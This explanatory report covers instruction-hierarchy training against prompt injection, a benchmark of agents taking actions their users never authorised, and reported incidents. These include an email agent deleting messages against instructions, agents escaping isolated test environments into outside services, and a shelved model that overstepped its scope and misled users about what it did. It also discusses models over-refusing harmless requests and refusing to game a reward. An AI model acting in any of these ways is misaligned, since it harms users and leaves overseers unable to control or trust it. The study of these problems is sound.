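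OpenAI's first published remedy was to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then text returned by tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or decline. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not act as a gardening adviser.

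The researchers generated the training examples largely with language models. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and used the response to the whole request as the target. For conflicting instructions, the target was usually the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

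The trained model resisted conflicting instructions better than a similar model trained without these examples, by up to 63% on the main tests. The improvement was up to 34% on kinds of conflict that the researchers left out of training, including instructions in the output of tools other than a browser. The trained model was also less likely to accept some harmless requests that looked suspicious. Both models had SFT and RLHF, so the comparison shows the effect of the examples but not of human ratings.

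The rule for tools was also crude. It required the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, and Wallace and colleagues list this among the things to refine. An agent that obeyed the rule strictly couldn't follow an installation guide even if the user had told it to.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking more exactly. The order is now system, developer, user, tool, where the system message comes from the company that provides the model. Starting with every possible response, they go down the ranks and narrow the set:

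new set = old set ∩ responses that satisfy this instruction, or the old set if that would leave nothing

Suppose a company's message tells a model to book travel only through the company's own agency, and an employee asks for a train ticket under 80 pounds. The model can satisfy both instructions, so both apply. If the employee then asks for a ticket from another seller, the instructions conflict, and the model follows the company's rule.

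The researchers trained the model using reinforcement learning with a task reward. In each task, a higher-ranked message sets a simple constraint, such as answering only yes or no. A second model writes a lower-ranked message that conflicts with it, and a short program checks whether the response meets the constraint. They avoided language-model judges because a model in training can exploit a judge's mistakes. They also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would reflect how the model prioritized the instructions rather than how hard the task was.

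A model could earn this reward by refusing anything that looks like a conflict, so the training set included harmless requests where a refusal counted as a failure. When the researchers left those requests out, average resistance to conflicting instructions rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who measured only resistance would have chosen this version. But the score for accepting harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

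With the full training set, GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of conflicting instructions in tool results, its score rose from 0.44 to 1.00, but on a public test it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try to make the models break their rules. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, on 11.7% with the trained one, and on 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the responses.

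By contrast, a score designed to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary of the work, lists both figures under the heading "No capability regressions". The drops are small, and the preference score measures style. Still, training on that score alone would not have rewarded greater resistance.

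Comparisons can teach these priorities if someone builds the right pairs. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes pairs in which programs produce both responses by carrying out two different text-processing instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and uses a form of DPO that accounts for how severe a violation is. The difficulty with ordinary human comparisons may therefore lie more in the pairs evaluators are given than in comparison as a method.

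OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates when conflicting instructions came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Even a model that ranked every instruction perfectly could exceed its authority, because a ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. Suppose the train ticket costs 64 pounds and the booking page tells customers to add insurance for 10. The total of 74 pounds is within the user's limit and the user never mentioned insurance, so the page's instruction conflicts with nothing. An agent following the formula literally would buy the insurance, even though the user hasn't authorised it. The 2024 version avoids this by having the agent ignore every instruction on a page.

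### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users never authorised. They base their definition of unauthorised action on the law of agency, where a principal lets someone act on their behalf and under their control. Going beyond that permission is a breach even if it does no damage.

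Each task in the benchmark has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that go beyond it. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any action on the list. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the right fix, but exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

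The researchers started with 44 documented cases from news reports, forums, legal documents and research, then expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and health care. Each task puts pressure on the agent. The instruction may be vague, an urgent item may sit next to the ones the user mentioned, or an old note may describe a permission that has expired. In 118 tasks, the pressure comes from misleading text planted by an outsider. The software never blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without taking it. A language model plays the user, who answers questions and refuses anything out of scope but never volunteers a warning.

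Four models worked on every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the programs that run an agent's loop and supply its tools). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked before finishing | Overstepped when it asked | Overstepped when it didn't |
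|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 21.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 25.9% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often, and the overall rate barely changed. Among completed runs, 19.1% included an overstep. Configurations that completed more tasks didn't overstep any more or less often.

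In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under planted text. Training on conflicting instructions may have made models more cautious about text from third parties than about ambiguous requests from users, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Agents overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm as when it did (20.8% and 17.9%, a difference that chance could explain). A test that checked only for harm would have missed more than a third of the oversteps.

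Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That overstates the risk in everyday use, because every task in the benchmark contains a pressure known to cause trouble and most everyday errands don't. But the benchmark counts only the actions on its lists, so an agent that oversteps in a way not listed still passes. The runs were also short, at about five minutes and 35 turns at most.

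The failures were unevenly spread. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times each, 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task had at least one overstep. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would be about 47%. Particular agents evidently overstep repeatedly in particular situations, which helps developers decide what to train on.

Zhang and colleagues mention earlier proposals to restrict an agent's tools or require confirmation for sensitive actions, but they don't test a remedy. In their study, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. The difference held after adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't show that asking reduced overstepping, since agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is easy to see. The simulated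 user also gave ideal answers, while a real user might be unavailable or approve things without reading them.

An agent also has to ask in time and about the right thing. In 68.4% of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked and overstepped, it asked its first question only after the first overstep. *EAIR* (2026) reports a test in which one agent passed requests for protected company records to a second, which could ask about authorisation before answering. The second agent asked a question in only six of 90 runs, each time after opening the records. It asked about matters such as which financial year applied, never about what the person was allowed to see. The second agent was deliberately told to trust the first, so the test doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

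*DelegationBench* (2026) compares when models say an agent should ask a question with what they do as the agent, and finds that they ask less often than their judgements suggest. This resembles the gap between what models refuse to do in chat and what they do with tools.

### Is the preference signal to blame?

The criticism of preference ratings could mean that they reward overstepping, for instance because evaluators like work that looks finished, or that they provide no information about it, as in Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests, where chat data had left a gap. More preference tuning of the usual kind should make agents overstep more often in the first case and hardly change the rate in the second. Running the authorisation benchmark on checkpoints from before and after preference tuning would distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results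 are compatible with either.

Their results do show that preference training alone doesn't determine how often an agent oversteps. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the surrounding software, such as its standing instructions, its tools or the way it manages long inputs. Vague permission matters too, because some of the tasks leave the extent of the job unclear or use a phrase with two plausible readings. A reward can't supply information that the user left out, so at best it can teach the agent to ask.

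Lost context seems to have caused a widely discussed accident in 2026. In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that draws on her posts, reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

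Yue's instruction was explicit, so vague permission doesn't explain the deletions. If training had simply made the agent too eager to delete, the problem should also have appeared during the weeks when the same set-up worked on a test inbox. The difference was the amount of mail, and the rule seems to have been lost when the software compressed the agent's growing record to fit the model's input limit. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against this explanation, because her question returned the rule to the model's input, and a model trained to be agreeable would be likely to accept the accusation.

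Lost context may not explain everything. If only the last clause disappeared, the agent still had a request to suggest deletions, but it carried them out instead. A model with a stronger habit of asking might have stopped then, and preference training could help build that habit. But the damage also depended on the software's design. A program that required Yue's approval for each deletion would have blocked unapproved ones even after the model lost the rule, and a working stop button on her phone would have limited the loss.

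The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, is harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists it among several incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped isolated test environments and broke into outside services. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says the Australian government found that the agents had used similar but less extensive methods than those in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

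An agent reached a real health system from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so containment failed whatever the agent was trying to do. A reward for completing the test could have encouraged it to look for a way out, as in Shen's constructed tasks, where breaking a rule brought a higher reward than following it. But neither report describes the agent's instructions or reward, or gives any evidence that human ratings contributed. The case therefore supports the explanation from software design and leaves the role of training open.

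OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests showed that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its permission and more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

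According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also improved by showing less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it carried on without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles.

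A task reward that does not depend on permission could produce this combination, as it did in Shen's small model. Lost context and vague wording are weaker explanations because they would presumably have affected the earlier model too, provided OpenAI tested both the same way.

Human or AI ratings could have contributed, since an evaluator who reads only the final message may also prefer an agent that reports a finished job. This explains the misleading reports somewhat better than the overstepping, because a flattering summary would not increase a reward based only on checking the result. But OpenAI has published no comparison of training runs, and it was still looking for the cause when it shelved the model.

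Engadget reports that the company plans to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The person or system assigning that reward will need to see the tool calls, because Astra's own account of its work also failed the tests.
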